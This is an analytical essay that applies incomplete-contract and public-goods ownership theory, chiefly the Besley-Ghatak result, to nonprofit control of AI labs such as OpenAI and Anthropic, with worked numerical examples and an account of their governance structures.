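# Should a mission-driven nonprofit control a profit-seeking AI lab? The Besley-Ghatak ownership result and its conditions

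## Why ownership matters when contracts are incomplete

A company that develops advanced AI needs far more money than donors will give, so it turns to investors. If its founders also want it to serve everyone, they must decide whether the investors, a nonprofit with a public mission, or the two together get the final say over it. Economists have studied such questions since the 1980s under the property rights theory of the firm. The first results, for ordinary private companies, mostly favoured control by whoever makes the most important investment. In *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (2001), Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak extended the theory to goods that benefit both sides at once and reached a different conclusion, which seems to favour the nonprofit.

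OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows how large the sums can be. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, an organisation that may earn money but may not pay profits out to owners, and collected $137 million in cash donations. By 2019, according to OpenAI (2024), it expected to need something like $10 billion, and it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control to raise the money. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) describes a $110 billion round, with $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from the investment group SoftBank. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported further funding in November. The operating company is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit appoints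 its board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The theory starts from the fact that investors and founders can't agree beforehand on every decision the lab will take. If they could, they would write the decisions down, a court would enforce them, and it would hardly matter who owned the lab.

### What the contract leaves open

Until the early 1980s, formal economic theory dealt with complete contracts, in which the parties provide for everything that could happen. Lawyers had long known that real contracts are ambiguous and full of gaps. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his revised Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) recalls that he and Sanford Grossman asked who has the right to decide what the contract leaves out. They called this the residual control right and proposed that owning an asset means having that right over it.

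Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, illustrate the idea with a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants a second print run, which the contract doesn't cover. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it. The two will probably still agree on a deal, since the extra copies are profitable, but a printer who owns the press can refuse and will therefore get a better price.

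*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) narrows the right further. In its model, an owner's only right is to exclude other people from the asset, but this still gives the owner considerable power. A company that merely buys services from an AI lab can only stop dealing with the lab as a whole, which means losing the staff, code and models together. A company that owns the lab can dismiss individual researchers and keep everything else. People who need the models and machines to do their work will therefore try to please whoever controls access to them.

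Control in this sense is separate from a share of the profits. Hart and Moore point out that anyone can get part of a firm's income by contract, and needs ownership only to control its decisions. OpenAI's arrangements separate the two. The nonprofit held a 26% stake when the company reorganised in 2025, but its power over the board comes from a special class of shares. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that it would keep that power even if it sold the whole stake. For the purposes of the theory, then, the owner of a lab is the party with residual control, whatever its share of the earnings.

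### Hold-up

Suppose a cloud provider agrees to run a lab's models. To do this well, its engineers have to rewrite their networking software and rearrange their machines to suit this lab, and learn how the lab's training runs tend to fail. They must start before anyone knows what the finished models will look like, and therefore before the two sides can settle what the provider will charge, how much capacity will go to paying customers and how much to research, and what tests the lab must run before a release.

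A contract can cover some of the provider's contribution, because a judge can count chips and check delivery dates. Both sides can also see how well the engineers have fitted the system to the lab, but neither could prove it in court, so they can't write an enforceable promise about it. Economists call this kind of contribution a non-contractible investment. Hart explains that contractible investments don't cause the problem, since the parties can specify them and attach a payment. Cash is the plainest example, and it is much of what an AI lab wants from its investors. The theory applies most directly to what comes with the money, such as engineering effort and know-how.

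Once the engineers have done the adaptation, it is worth little to any other customer, so the provider has no good alternative if the lab presses for a lower price or more generous terms. This is the hold-up problem. Hart's example is a power plant built beside a coal mine. The contract does not mention ash, so the mine can supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to produce, and charge the plant a high price for switching to cleaner coal. Owners who expect this may build the plant halfway between several mines instead, even though transporting the coal then costs more. A cloud provider in the same position would keep its systems generic. The main loss is the adaptation the provider never makes, since an unfair price only transfers money between the parties.

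Investors who contribute only cash often ask for control too, because it protects them from a manager whom the contract does not fully bind. Hart notes that they might fear such a manager will pay large salaries instead of dividends, pursue a strategy they dislike, or stay on as chief executive after a better candidate has appeared.

### The rule for private goods

A hypothetical example illustrates how ownership changes the provider's decision. Suppose the adaptation costs the provider 4 and raises the two parties' combined earnings by 6. The joint surplus, meaning the two parties' gains minus their costs, ignoring everyone else, would be 2, so the adaptation is worth doing. But the parties bargain over the 6 only after the provider has spent the 4.

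What each party can get depends on its default payoff, which is what it would have if bargaining failed and the owner carried on alone. Economists usually assume that each party receives its default payoff plus half of the total gain from agreeing.

If the lab owns the project's assets (the models, the code and the dedicated machines), it shuts the provider out when talks fail. The provider then gets nothing for its work, and the lab gets nothing from the adaptation because the know-how leaves with the engineers. Agreement therefore adds the full 6, and each side takes 3, which leaves the provider 1 short of its costs. Because the provider foresees this loss, it does not adapt.

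When the provider owns the same assets instead, it can hire other researchers if talks fail and still earn 4 from the adapted system, while the original team gets nothing. Agreement adds 2, and the provider takes half of that, so it ends up with 5 and goes ahead.

| | Lab owns | Provider owns |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's default payoff | 0 | 4 |
| Lab's default payoff | 0 | 0 |
| Extra gain from agreement | 6 | 2 |
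| Provider would receive | 3 | 5 |
| Provider's result after its cost of 4 | −1 (so it does not adapt) | 1 |
| Joint surplus | 0 | 2 |

A formula in Moore's *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986* gives these figures more directly. With an equal split, a party puts equal weight on what its investment yields inside the relationship and what it would yield if the relationship broke down. The provider's weighted return is therefore ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5 as owner and ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3 without ownership. (Moore's investments vary continuously, so strictly the weights apply to the return on the last dollar.) Ownership only partly corrects underinvestment. If the adaptation had cost 5.5, it would still have been worth doing, but the provider would have declined even as owner. Hart and Moore prove that in their model some underinvestment remains however the parties divide control.

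Schmitz (2012), in *Incomplete contracts and optimal ownership of public goods*, recommends distinguishing bargaining position from bargaining power. A party's bargaining position is its default payoff, which changes with ownership. Its bargaining power is its share of the extra gain from agreement. That share is one half here, and the theory assumes it stays the same regardless of who the owner is.

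Now suppose the lab's researchers can also invest, by redesigning their training methods around this provider's machines, and that no contract covers this work. The redesign costs them 8 and adds 12. If talks failed, they could keep 8 of the 12 if they owned the assets and nothing if they didn't. As owners they would expect ½ × 12 + ½ × 8 = 10, so they would do the work. Without ownership they would expect only 6, which is less than the cost, so they would not. Each side therefore invests only if it owns the assets, and both cannot own them. The lab should have control, because the joint surplus is then 4, compared with 2 under the provider's control.

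Under the older rule, which economists usually credit to Grossman, Hart and Moore, ownership should go to the party whose non-contractible investment matters more. This is because ownership strengthens the owner's bargaining position and weakens the other party's. Hart and Moore show that if only one party has such an investment to make, that party should own everything. Moore sums up the lesson as "Important people should be bosses". The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) gives the example of an inventor who needs a machine and a distribution channel. The inventor should perhaps own both, even if they know nothing about production or distribution, because inventive effort is the hardest thing to put in a contract.

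In an example from Hart and Moore, a chef on a luxury yacht can learn a special cuisine at a cost of 100, and the result is worth 240 to the only rich customer in those waters. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the customer. A three-way split would leave the chef with 80, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef has to bargain only with the customer. A two-way split gives the chef 120, which covers the cost.

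Grossman and Hart argue that if an investor bought the lab and promised to leave the researchers alone, the promise would give them little protection. Residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could list in advance, so an owner cannot sign a detailed agreement not to use them. The researchers know this, so they invest less than they would in a lab they owned. I expect the same problem when a nonprofit owns a lab and promises not to interfere with its investors.

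 The same difficulty faces a nonprofit whose investors would like a binding assurance that it will never block a product.

This reasoning rests on assumptions that the theory's founders treat with some caution. The basic model assumes that bargaining costs nothing and always ends in agreement, and that each party can afford any payment they agree on. More fundamentally, Grossman and Hart assumed that contracts are incomplete without fully explaining why, and Moore concedes that nobody has since produced a watertight explanation. Still, it seems safe to assume that contracts are incomplete for AI labs. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It is hard to imagine a judge using that statement to determine which tests a model must pass or how much computing power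 should go to safety research.

### When both sides enjoy the result

A more serious problem for the older rule is that the gain in these examples was always money. Money is a private good, so a dollar that goes to the provider does not go to the lab. The provider, as owner, could therefore leave the lab with nothing by shutting out its team, which is why the provider's position was so strong.

A mission-driven nonprofit wants something else from the project, such as fewer AI accidents. Suppose the adapted system makes it possible to train models that are much less likely to cause them, and that both the nonprofit and the provider care about this, though the nonprofit cares more. Fewer accidents are a public good in the economic sense because one party's benefit does not reduce the other's, and neither can exclude the other from it. The owner can still lock the nonprofit's staff out of the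 building, but the nonprofit will still benefit from the safer models for as long as someone makes them.

Now suppose the provider owns the project and has already done the work. If talks with the nonprofit fail, the provider will carry on alone, and the nonprofit will get much of what it wanted without paying. The nonprofit therefore has little reason to offer the provider anything. Ownership here seems to weaken the provider's bargaining position and discourage it from investing, although it was supposed to do the opposite. Besley and Ghatak concluded that the party who values such a good most should own it, even when only the other party invests.

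## The Besley-Ghatak model step by step

Besley and Ghatak introduce their argument with the example of a school. A government agency can improve the school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a local educational NGO, which cares a great deal about the children. The NGO has cash but cannot make the improvement itself. The improvement is worth doing because its combined value of 6 exceeds its cost, but the government would lose 1 by paying for it alone.

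The NGO would gladly contribute, but it has no reliable way to pay, because no court can judge whether the school has improved in the sense the two parties have in mind. If the NGO pays in advance, the government can keep the money and change nothing. If the NGO promises to pay later, it can break the promise once the school has improved. The two can therefore agree beforehand only on who will own the school. They bargain over money after the government has decided whether to spend the 2.

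If the government owns the school and has done the work, it has little to bargain with. If the talks fail, it will finish the project anyway, because it has already spent the 2 and finishing brings it 1. The NGO would then get its 5 without paying, so it offers no money. The government would end up with 1 − 2 = −1. It foresees this, so it leaves the school as it is.

The NGO's position is much weaker if it owns the school, because it cannot complete the improvement without the government's people. If the talks fail, neither side gets anything, so they split the full 6 equally. The NGO gets 5 from the improvement and pays the government 2. With its own benefit of 1, the government receives 3, which leaves it a net gain of 1 after the cost of investing, so it invests.

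| | Government owns | NGO owns |
|---|---|---|
| Government's default payoff | 1 | 0 |
| NGO's default payoff | 5 | 0 |
| Extra gain from agreement | 0 | 6 |
| Government would receive | 1 | 3 |
| Government's result after its cost of 2 | −1 (so it does not invest) | 1 |
| Joint surplus | 0 | 4 |

Once the work is done, the NGO would get 5 as a bystander and only 3 as the owner, but if it is a bystander, nobody does the work.

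The example assumes that the NGO could get no use out of the government's work if the government's people left. Suppose instead that half of the improvement would stay in the school. The NGO's default payoff as owner would then be 2.5 and the government's 0.5, which leaves 3 to divide. The government would receive 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, just enough to cover its cost. If more than half stayed, the government would not invest under either owner. The share of a party's contribution that stays in the project after that party leaves is called the spillover, written λ.

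### Three stages and a bargain

In the general model, each party can invest any amount. Besley and Ghatak keep the government and the NGO as the two parties, but they note that the analysis covers any organisation that cares directly about the project, including a for-profit firm. The parties could therefore also be a nonprofit and an investor.

Their investments, like the cloud provider's adaptation, consist of project-specific knowledge and skills. Besley and Ghatak mention specialised training, and the trust that staff build up with the people they serve. The project itself is everything that is not in somebody's head: equipment, buildings, patents, cash, a name, and the rights and duties under existing contracts. Events run as follows:

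1. The parties decide who will own the project, and the owner designs it.
2. Each party chooses how much to invest. Neither can take its investment back.
3. They bargain over whether to carry on together, and over how much one should pay the other.

Let b be the amount of the public good that the project produces if the parties stay together, and B the smaller amount that the owner would produce alone. The nonprofit values each unit of the good at θN, and the investor values it at θI. If they could write a complete contract, each would invest until one more dollar raised their combined benefit by exactly one dollar.

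They can't, so each thinks ahead to the bargain in the third stage. If the talks fail, the nonprofit gets θN × B and the investor gets θI × B, whoever the owner is, because both still enjoy what the owner produces. Agreement adds (θN + θI) × (b − B). As in the earlier examples, Besley and Ghatak split this extra gain equally, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. A little algebra turns the rule into a payment from the nonprofit to the investor:

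payment = ½ × (θN − θI) × (b − B)

The last term, b − B, is the amount of the good that a breakdown would destroy. When the nonprofit is the keener party, it would lose more than the investor from each unit lost, so it pays the investor to stay in the project. The payment rises with the amount that a breakdown would destroy. In the school example, the NGO pays ½ × (5 − 1) × 1 = 2 if it owns the school, and nothing if the government does. Besley and Ghatak point out that in their model money always flows from the keener party to the other, whoever owns the project.

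### Why the keener party should own

Besley and Ghatak's main result needs one assumption about technology, their Assumption 1. If the parties split up, an extra dollar of investment must keep more of its value when the party who made it owns the project. This seems natural for know-how, because an owner stays with the project and can keep using what it has learned, while a partner who leaves takes part of its contribution away.

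Given this assumption, Besley and Ghatak prove in Proposition 1 that both parties invest too little under either owner, but that both invest more, and joint surplus is therefore higher, if the party with the higher valuation owns the project. A corollary, contrary to the older rule, is that the party with the lower valuation should not be the owner even if its investment is the more important one, or the only one. If the two valuations are equal, it doesn't matter which party owns the project.

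As expected, the keener party, here the nonprofit, invests more when it has control. More surprisingly, the investor also invests more when the nonprofit has control, and the payment formula explains why. The nonprofit pays the investor for whatever a breakdown would destroy. If the investor owns the project, its own contribution would survive a breakdown, so the nonprofit pays nothing for it. If the nonprofit owns the project, part of the investor's contribution would leave with the investor, so the nonprofit has to pay to keep that part. An investor who cares little about the good itself therefore gains more from contributing when the nonprofit owns the project.

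The same formula works in the opposite direction for the nonprofit. Each unit it adds to the project is worth θN to it, but if a breakdown would destroy some of what it added, it must also pay the investor more to prevent one. When the nonprofit is the owner, it avoids this extra payment on its own work. Nonprofit ownership therefore encourages both investments.

*Nature of Human Capital, Technology and Ownership of Public Goods* (Halonen-Akatwijuka, 2010) explains the mechanism through default payoffs. Any investment in a public good raises both parties' default payoffs, but the keener party's rises more. The keener party therefore strengthens its bargaining position when it invests, while the other party weakens its own. The best owner is the one that maximizes the first effect and minimizes the second, which under Assumption 1 is the keener party.

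*Optimal Ownership of Public Goods under Asymmetric Information* (Schmitz 2021) makes the result easier to see by assuming that the non-owner's contribution is lost entirely if bargaining breaks down. An owner then invests in proportion to its own valuation, and a non-owner in proportion to the average of the two parties' valuations. That average is lower than the keener party's valuation and higher than the other party's, so both parties invest more when the keener party is the owner. Each party's cost of investing affects how much it invests but not which owner is better.

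Besley and Ghatak (2004) argue in *Public Goods and Economic Development* that public goods differ from private goods because a party the owner dismisses after the investment still cares about the project's outcome.

Besley and Ghatak look for support in the work of NGOs in developing countries. In Tanzania, for instance, churches managed a district hospital and trained its staff while the government supplied money and personnel. They also cite a United Nations report, according to which governments had far greater resources but NGOs had the advantage of giving the rural poor higher priority. They call this a clear confirmation of their main result, which seems too strong. The report is evidence that NGOs care more about the poor, which the theory already assumes. It doesn't show whether NGO ownership led anyone to invest more.

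### A numerical example

In the school example, only one party can invest, and it chooses only whether to do so. The next example keeps the same valuations, θN = 5 for the nonprofit and θI = 1 for the investor, but lets both choose how much to spend. A party that spends x adds 2√x units to the public good. Spending 1 adds 2 units, spending 4 adds 4, and spending 9 adds 6, so each further unit costs more than the last. If the parties split up and the owner carries on alone, half of the other party's contribution is lost (λ = ½). Besley and Ghatak use the same square-root form in an illustration, but the numbers here are invented, and the results below come from applying the model's formulas to them.

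How much each party invests depends on its marginal reward, k, which is what it expects to gain, after bargaining, from adding one more unit. It keeps spending until the next unit would cost more than k. With the square-root form, it spends k² and adds 2k units. Each unit is worth 6 to the two parties together, so its investment contributes 6 × 2k − k², or 12k − k², to joint surplus.

Ideally, each party would count the full 6 as its reward. Each would spend 36 to add 12 units worth 72, for a net contribution of 72 − 36 = 36. The joint surplus would be 72.

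With these valuations, the nonprofit pays the investor ½ × (5 − 1) = 2 for every unit that a breakdown would destroy.

If the nonprofit owns the project, all of its own contribution would survive a breakdown. An extra unit from the nonprofit therefore doesn't change the payment, and its reward for that unit is its valuation, 5. The investor values each extra unit it adds at 1. Half of that unit would leave with the investor in a breakdown, so the payment it receives also rises by 1, making its reward 2. The nonprofit spends 25 and the investor 4. After subtracting this spending, the nonprofit's work adds 60 − 25 = 35 and the investor's adds 24 − 4 = 20, for a joint surplus of 55.

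Under investor ownership, the investor's contribution would survive a breakdown, so the investor receives no payment for it and has a reward of only 1. The nonprofit still values each extra unit it contributes at 5, but half of that unit would be lost in a breakdown, so it must pay the investor 1 more, which reduces its own reward to 4. The investor spends 1 and the nonprofit spends 16, and joint surplus is 11 + 32 = 43.

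Both therefore invest less when the investor is in control, and the investor's spending falls from 4 to 1. Improving the investor's technology doesn't reverse the ranking. If each dollar it spent had the effect of ten, its contribution would grow tenfold under either owner, and joint surplus would be 235 under nonprofit control and 142 under investor control.

The ranking reverses if the owner can shut the other party out of the benefit as well as the work. An investor who owned such a project would keep the whole value of its contribution after a breakdown, 1 per unit, while the nonprofit would get nothing. The investor's marginal reward would be ½ × 6 + ½ × 1 = 3.5. Under nonprofit ownership, the nonprofit would keep half of each unit the investor had added, worth 2.5 to it, and the investor's marginal reward would be ½ × 6 − ½ × 2.5 = 1.75. The investor would therefore put in more effort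 as owner, as the older rule predicts.

### Sharing control

Proposition 1 compares one sole owner with another. Besley and Ghatak also consider joint ownership, which gives each party a veto over the project. If bargaining breaks down, the project yields nothing and both default payoffs are zero. Francesconi and Muthoo, in *Control Rights in Complex Partnerships*, distinguish this from shared authority, in which each party controls some of the decisions. A lab whose nonprofit decided on safety while its investors decided on sales would have shared authority in their sense. If both had to approve every decision, the lab would have joint ownership.

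In the numerical example, joint ownership puts every unit at risk, so the nonprofit pays the investor 2 per unit. This raises the investor's marginal reward to 1 + 2 = 3 and lowers the nonprofit's to 5 − 2 = 3. Each spends 9 and contributes 27 to the joint surplus, which totals 54.

| | Nonprofit owns | Joint ownership | Investor owns | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's marginal reward | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
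| Investor's marginal reward | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Nonprofit spends | 25 | 9 | 16 | 36 |
| Investor spends | 4 | 9 | 1 | 36 |
| Units of the public good | 14 | 12 | 10 | 24 |
| Joint surplus | 55 | 54 | 43 | 72 |
| Joint surplus if only the investor can invest | 20 | 27 | 11 | 36 |

Under Proposition 2, joint ownership gives the less keen party its strongest incentive to invest and the keener party its weakest. It can produce a higher joint surplus than sole ownership by the keener party if the less keen party's investment is important enough.

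The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which only the investor can invest. Sole control by the nonprofit yields a total of 20, and joint ownership with a shared veto yields 27. Even the nonprofit prefers joint ownership, where it gains 18 instead of 16, because the larger investment more than makes up for the larger payment. The investor gains 4 under nonprofit control, 9 under joint ownership and only 1 as sole owner.

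This limits how far the result applies to nonprofits and their investors. In the original model, if the choice is between two sole owners, the party that cares more about the project should own it. But sole nonprofit control comes second to a shared veto if a shared veto is possible, only the investor has an investment to make, and at least some of the investor's contribution would remain if it left. The case for sole nonprofit control therefore depends on the nonprofit having something of its own to contribute that no contract can cover.

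When both sides can invest, the choice is close, and modest changes to the numbers can reverse it. Moving from joint ownership to nonprofit ownership adds 8 to joint surplus through the nonprofit's investment and subtracts 7 through the investor's. Joint ownership would come out ahead if a dollar from the investor achieved as much as about $1.15 from the nonprofit. It would also come out ahead if the spillover rose from 50% to more than about 56%. The nonprofit would then lose less if the investor left and would pay less to prevent it, so the investor would invest less under nonprofit ownership. If nothing would stay behind when the investor left, the investor would have the same reward of 3 under either arrangement. Nonprofit ownership would then yield 62, compared with 54 under joint ownership.

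Joint ownership encourages the investor only because so much would be lost if negotiations failed. In the example, a nonprofit that owned the project and lost its investor could still produce 12 of the planned 14 units, while under joint ownership the two would produce nothing. Negotiations always succeed in the model, so this risk does not count against joint ownership there, but anyone considering giving two parties a veto over a real organisation would have to take it seriously.

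Both parties could also hold the project without a veto. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Pafilis (2020), in *Common Ownership of Public Goods*, study this arrangement, in which neither owner can restrict the other's access, as with villagers who share an irrigation system. The parties have nothing to bargain over, so each invests according to only its own valuation. In the numerical example, the marginal rewards would be 5 and 1, and joint surplus would be 46. That is slightly better than investor ownership but worse than nonprofit ownership, where the investor earns something because the nonprofit wants to keep it involved. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Pafilis find the same general ranking, with common ownership below ownership by the party that values the project more, when the parties deal with each other only once.

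### How the parties would agree on an owner

A high joint surplus doesn't mean that both parties are better off. After all payments and costs, the gains in the numerical example divide like this when both can invest:

| | Nonprofit owns | Joint ownership | Investor owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's gain | 41 | 27 | 26 |
| Investor's gain | 14 | 27 | 17 |
| Joint surplus | 55 | 54 | 43 |

The investor would rather own the project than leave it to the nonprofit, because as owner it gains 17 instead of 14. It spends less of its own money and still benefits from the nonprofit's work. Besley and Ghatak nevertheless assume that the parties choose the arrangement with the highest joint surplus. The parties can do this because they can divide the surplus with a lump-sum payment at the start, as Schmitz spells out in his version of the model. The nonprofit gains 15 by taking the project over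 from the investor, so it can compensate the investor for losing 3.

The nonprofit would have much more trouble persuading the investor to give up a shared veto. The investor would lose 13 and the nonprofit would gain 14, so a deal is possible, but only if the nonprofit pays at least 13 before the project has produced anything. A nonprofit that sought investors because it was short of money may not have that much.

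### When either party could do the work

So far, each party's investment has added something of its own. Besley and Ghatak also consider perfect substitutes, where only the total investment matters. For instance, a nonprofit's engineers might do the same work as the investor's. In this case, only the party with the higher valuation invests, and it should also be the owner (Proposition 5).

The party that values the project more always has the higher marginal reward, so it continues spending after the other has stopped, and the other can leave all the spending to it. With the valuations of 5 and 1 and the same square-root form, a nonprofit that owned the project would spend 25, the investor would spend nothing, and joint surplus would be 35. The original result's striking separation between owner and investor disappears, because it requires an investor who can contribute something the nonprofit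 cannot supply for itself.

### What the result takes for granted

Besley and Ghatak test several of their own assumptions, and other economists have since dropped more of them. The result depends on the following conditions:

- The project's benefit is wholly public, and both parties value it for its own sake. Besley and Ghatak change this in Propositions 3 and 4, which deal with a firm that wants only money and with investments that also bring private returns. Francesconi and Muthoo consider goods from which an owner can partly exclude the other party.
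- Both parties want the same thing built. In Proposition 6 they disagree about the design, and the owner chooses it.
- The only gains that count are those of the two parties, so the arrangement that is best for them could still be bad for the public.
- Owners can use their own investment without the other party. Assumption 1 excludes cases in which one side's departure makes the other's work useless but some of that work would have survived under the other owner. Halonen-Akatwijuka objects that such cases can easily occur, since how much of a party's work stays behind has no clear connection with how badly that party needs its partner.
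- The parties split the extra gain from agreement equally. When Schmitz allowed other splits in 2012, he found that the choice of owner no longer depended on valuations alone.
- Bargaining costs nothing and always succeeds, and each party knows how much the other values the good. Müller and Schmitz (2017), in *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods in the Presence of Transaction Costs*, add a cost that a party must pay before talks can begin. Schmitz makes each party's valuation private.
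- Each party can afford whatever payment the two agree on, including any lump sum at the start.
- The parties deal with each other only once. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Pafilis let them invest repeatedly, so that each has a future relationship to lose if it lets the other down.
- The owner remains the owner. In the school example the NGO has 3 if it keeps the school and bargains, but it would have 5 if it gave the school to the government after the investment and let the government finish the work. A government that expected this would never invest, so the NGO's ownership helps only if the NGO cannot easily give it up.

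## Who the parties are in an AI lab

In Besley and Ghatak's school example, one agency could improve the school and one NGO cared about the children. An AI lab has many investors, several suppliers of computing power, a large staff and, in the cases considered here, a nonprofit or trust with a public mission. To apply the result, we have to decide which of these parties corresponds to the nonprofit in the model, which corresponds to the investor, and what each contributes that no contract can cover.

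### The public good

OpenAI's mission covers many benefits. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) mentions faster medical breakthroughs, more personalised health care and teaching, and new creative tools. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (Jones) divides the original purpose into two parts. The lab was to develop the technology before anyone else could make it their private property, and to withhold it until it was safe. Jones compares this to a charity that wants a cure for a fatal disease to reach everyone but must make sure it doesn't release a virus instead.

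Personalised teaching can count as a public good in the model even though a company can refuse it to anyone who doesn't pay, because the model requires only that the nonprofit and the investor cannot exclude each other from the benefit. Like the NGO in the school example, a nonprofit that wants poor students to have good tutors benefits when those students learn, whoever runs the lab.

A reduction in AI accidents fits the definition of a public good more easily than safety research, which fits it if the lab publishes its findings. An owner who keeps the findings secret can stop the other party from using them elsewhere, although both parties still benefit from the safer models. The revenue from those models is a private good, and much of a lab's work produces both revenue and public benefits.

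### Who contributes what

The theory is about contributions that no contract can cover, and some parties make considerably more of these than others.

| Party | What a contract can cover | What it can't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Financial investors | Cash, dates of payment, price of the shares | Very little |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Number of chips, delivery dates, fees | Effort spent fitting their systems to the lab |
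| Staff | Salary, shares, job description | Ideas, care in testing, willingness to report a problem |
| Nonprofit or trust | Grants, number of board seats | Judgement about safety, a reputation for keeping to the mission |

OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft show how much contracts can cover. According to a post on bubbles.town about Microsoft's accounts, Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion and had paid $11.8 billion of it by the end of March 2026. Chambers reports in *OpenAI restructures as public-benefit corporation and extends Microsoft partnership* that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Deutscher cites a report that OpenAI has more than $665 billion in chip and data-centre commitments. Courts can enforce promises like these fairly well, so the promises give little reason to prefer one owner to another.

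Microsoft is also hard to classify, because it is a shareholder in OpenAI, a supplier to it and a user of its technology. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, puts Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at $10 billion in the quarter to the end of September, about 11% of Microsoft's total. If the relationship broke down, Microsoft would lose some of the value of its OpenAI shares and also a very large customer, which the investor in the model does not have.

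There is also more than one investor. Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others took part in the $122 billion round that OpenAI completed in March 2026, according to Deutscher. Most of them probably contribute little besides cash, so the investor in Besley and Ghatak's model best corresponds to a strategic partner like Microsoft, whose engineers have to adapt its systems to the lab.

The nonprofit's contribution is the most doubtful entry in the table, and the case for sole nonprofit control rather than a shared veto depends on it. In its first years, OpenAI's nonprofit employed the researchers. Weiss (2026) reports in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that by 2024 the for-profit company was hiring the people who worked on for-profit projects. The nonprofit began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times article that Slashdot quotes in *OpenAI's Nonprofit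 Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Today the nonprofit mainly contributes oversight and credibility to the lab.

Researchers are distinct from the nonprofit because they have their own wishes and can leave. But if they work harder or more carefully because a nonprofit is in charge, one could count their effort as part of its contribution, which would then be very large. The model has only two parties and no rule for assigning the researchers to either.

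### How OpenAI separated control from ownership of shares

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 to benefit humanity "unconstrained by the need to generate financial return", in the words of its first announcement. According to Jones, they pledged $1 billion, far more than it eventually received in cash donations. OpenAI had no shareholders, and Weiss notes that under its 2016 bylaws the directors reportedly chose and removed one another. The board was therefore the owner in the theory's sense and had no investors to bargain with.

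Jones explains that this didn't last because people who might have donated to OpenAI invested in its competitors once the technology's commercial value became clear, and because each new breakthrough cost more than the last. The nonprofit controlled the 2019 subsidiary through an intermediate company, and investors' returns were capped at a fixed multiple of what they had put in.

Weiss describes the arrangement as it stood in August 2024. A majority of the nonprofit's directors held no shares in the company, and all of them had a duty to the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on the board, and reportedly gave up that position too. It had no formal say in who ran the lab, though it reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits (The Decoder, *OpenAI restructures under new foundation Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*).

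After a long dispute, OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025, with a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation and a company called OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI says the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. At the reorganisation, Microsoft held about 27% of the shares, the Foundation held 26%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

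Microsoft still reported a stake of about 27% at the end of March 2026. Its stake and the Foundation's may both have shrunk since then, because new investors normally receive new shares, but both have risen in value. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares another $26.8 billion, according to the tax filing that Slashdot describes. These changes don't affect the Foundation's power over the board.

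The reorganisation changed what the nonprofit gains from the company's success. It was previously to receive whatever was left once investors had reached their caps, but it now holds ordinary shares that rise and fall in value with everyone else's. OpenAI presents this as aligning long-term incentives, but it also gives the nonprofit owner much the same financial interest as the investors.

### Anthropic's trust

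In 2023 Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some control over the company but almost no economic share in it. Weiss describes the trust using Anthropic's own account and one by its lawyers. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. It also has certain protections against actions that would significantly alter the company.

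The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although Anthropic chose the first group. The trust exists for a purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, so unlike an ordinary trust, it has no particular beneficiaries who can complain if the trustees neglect them.

The trust is less clearly the owner in the theory's sense than the Foundation is. A majority of the board can decide most of what contracts leave open. But a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees must also weigh shareholders' financial interests against the mission. The trust seems closer to an owner whose rights last only while most investors accept them.

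| | OpenAI in 2024 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic, as designed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's leadership | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation, which appoints every director | The trust, which eventually elects most directors |
| Mission body's economic share | Profits above investors' caps | About 26% at the start, plus a warrant | Almost none |
| Formal limit on its control | None held by investors | None held by investors | A shareholder supermajority can change the trust |

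Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, as was Elon Musk's xAI when it was founded. But this legal form doesn't determine who the owner is, because it leaves open who appoints the directors. Weiss doubts that it makes much difference even to the directors, because American courts already give directors of ordinary companies wide freedom to spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will pay off in the long run.

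### Formal control and actual influence

Weiss calls structures like these "aligned structuring", which means dividing a startup's control and profits to put the public interest first. In an ordinary startup, control moves gradually from the founders to the investors, as each large funding round gives a new investor a board seat. OpenAI and Anthropic instead gave much of the control to outsiders without a financial interest, whom Weiss calls Alignment Stewards.

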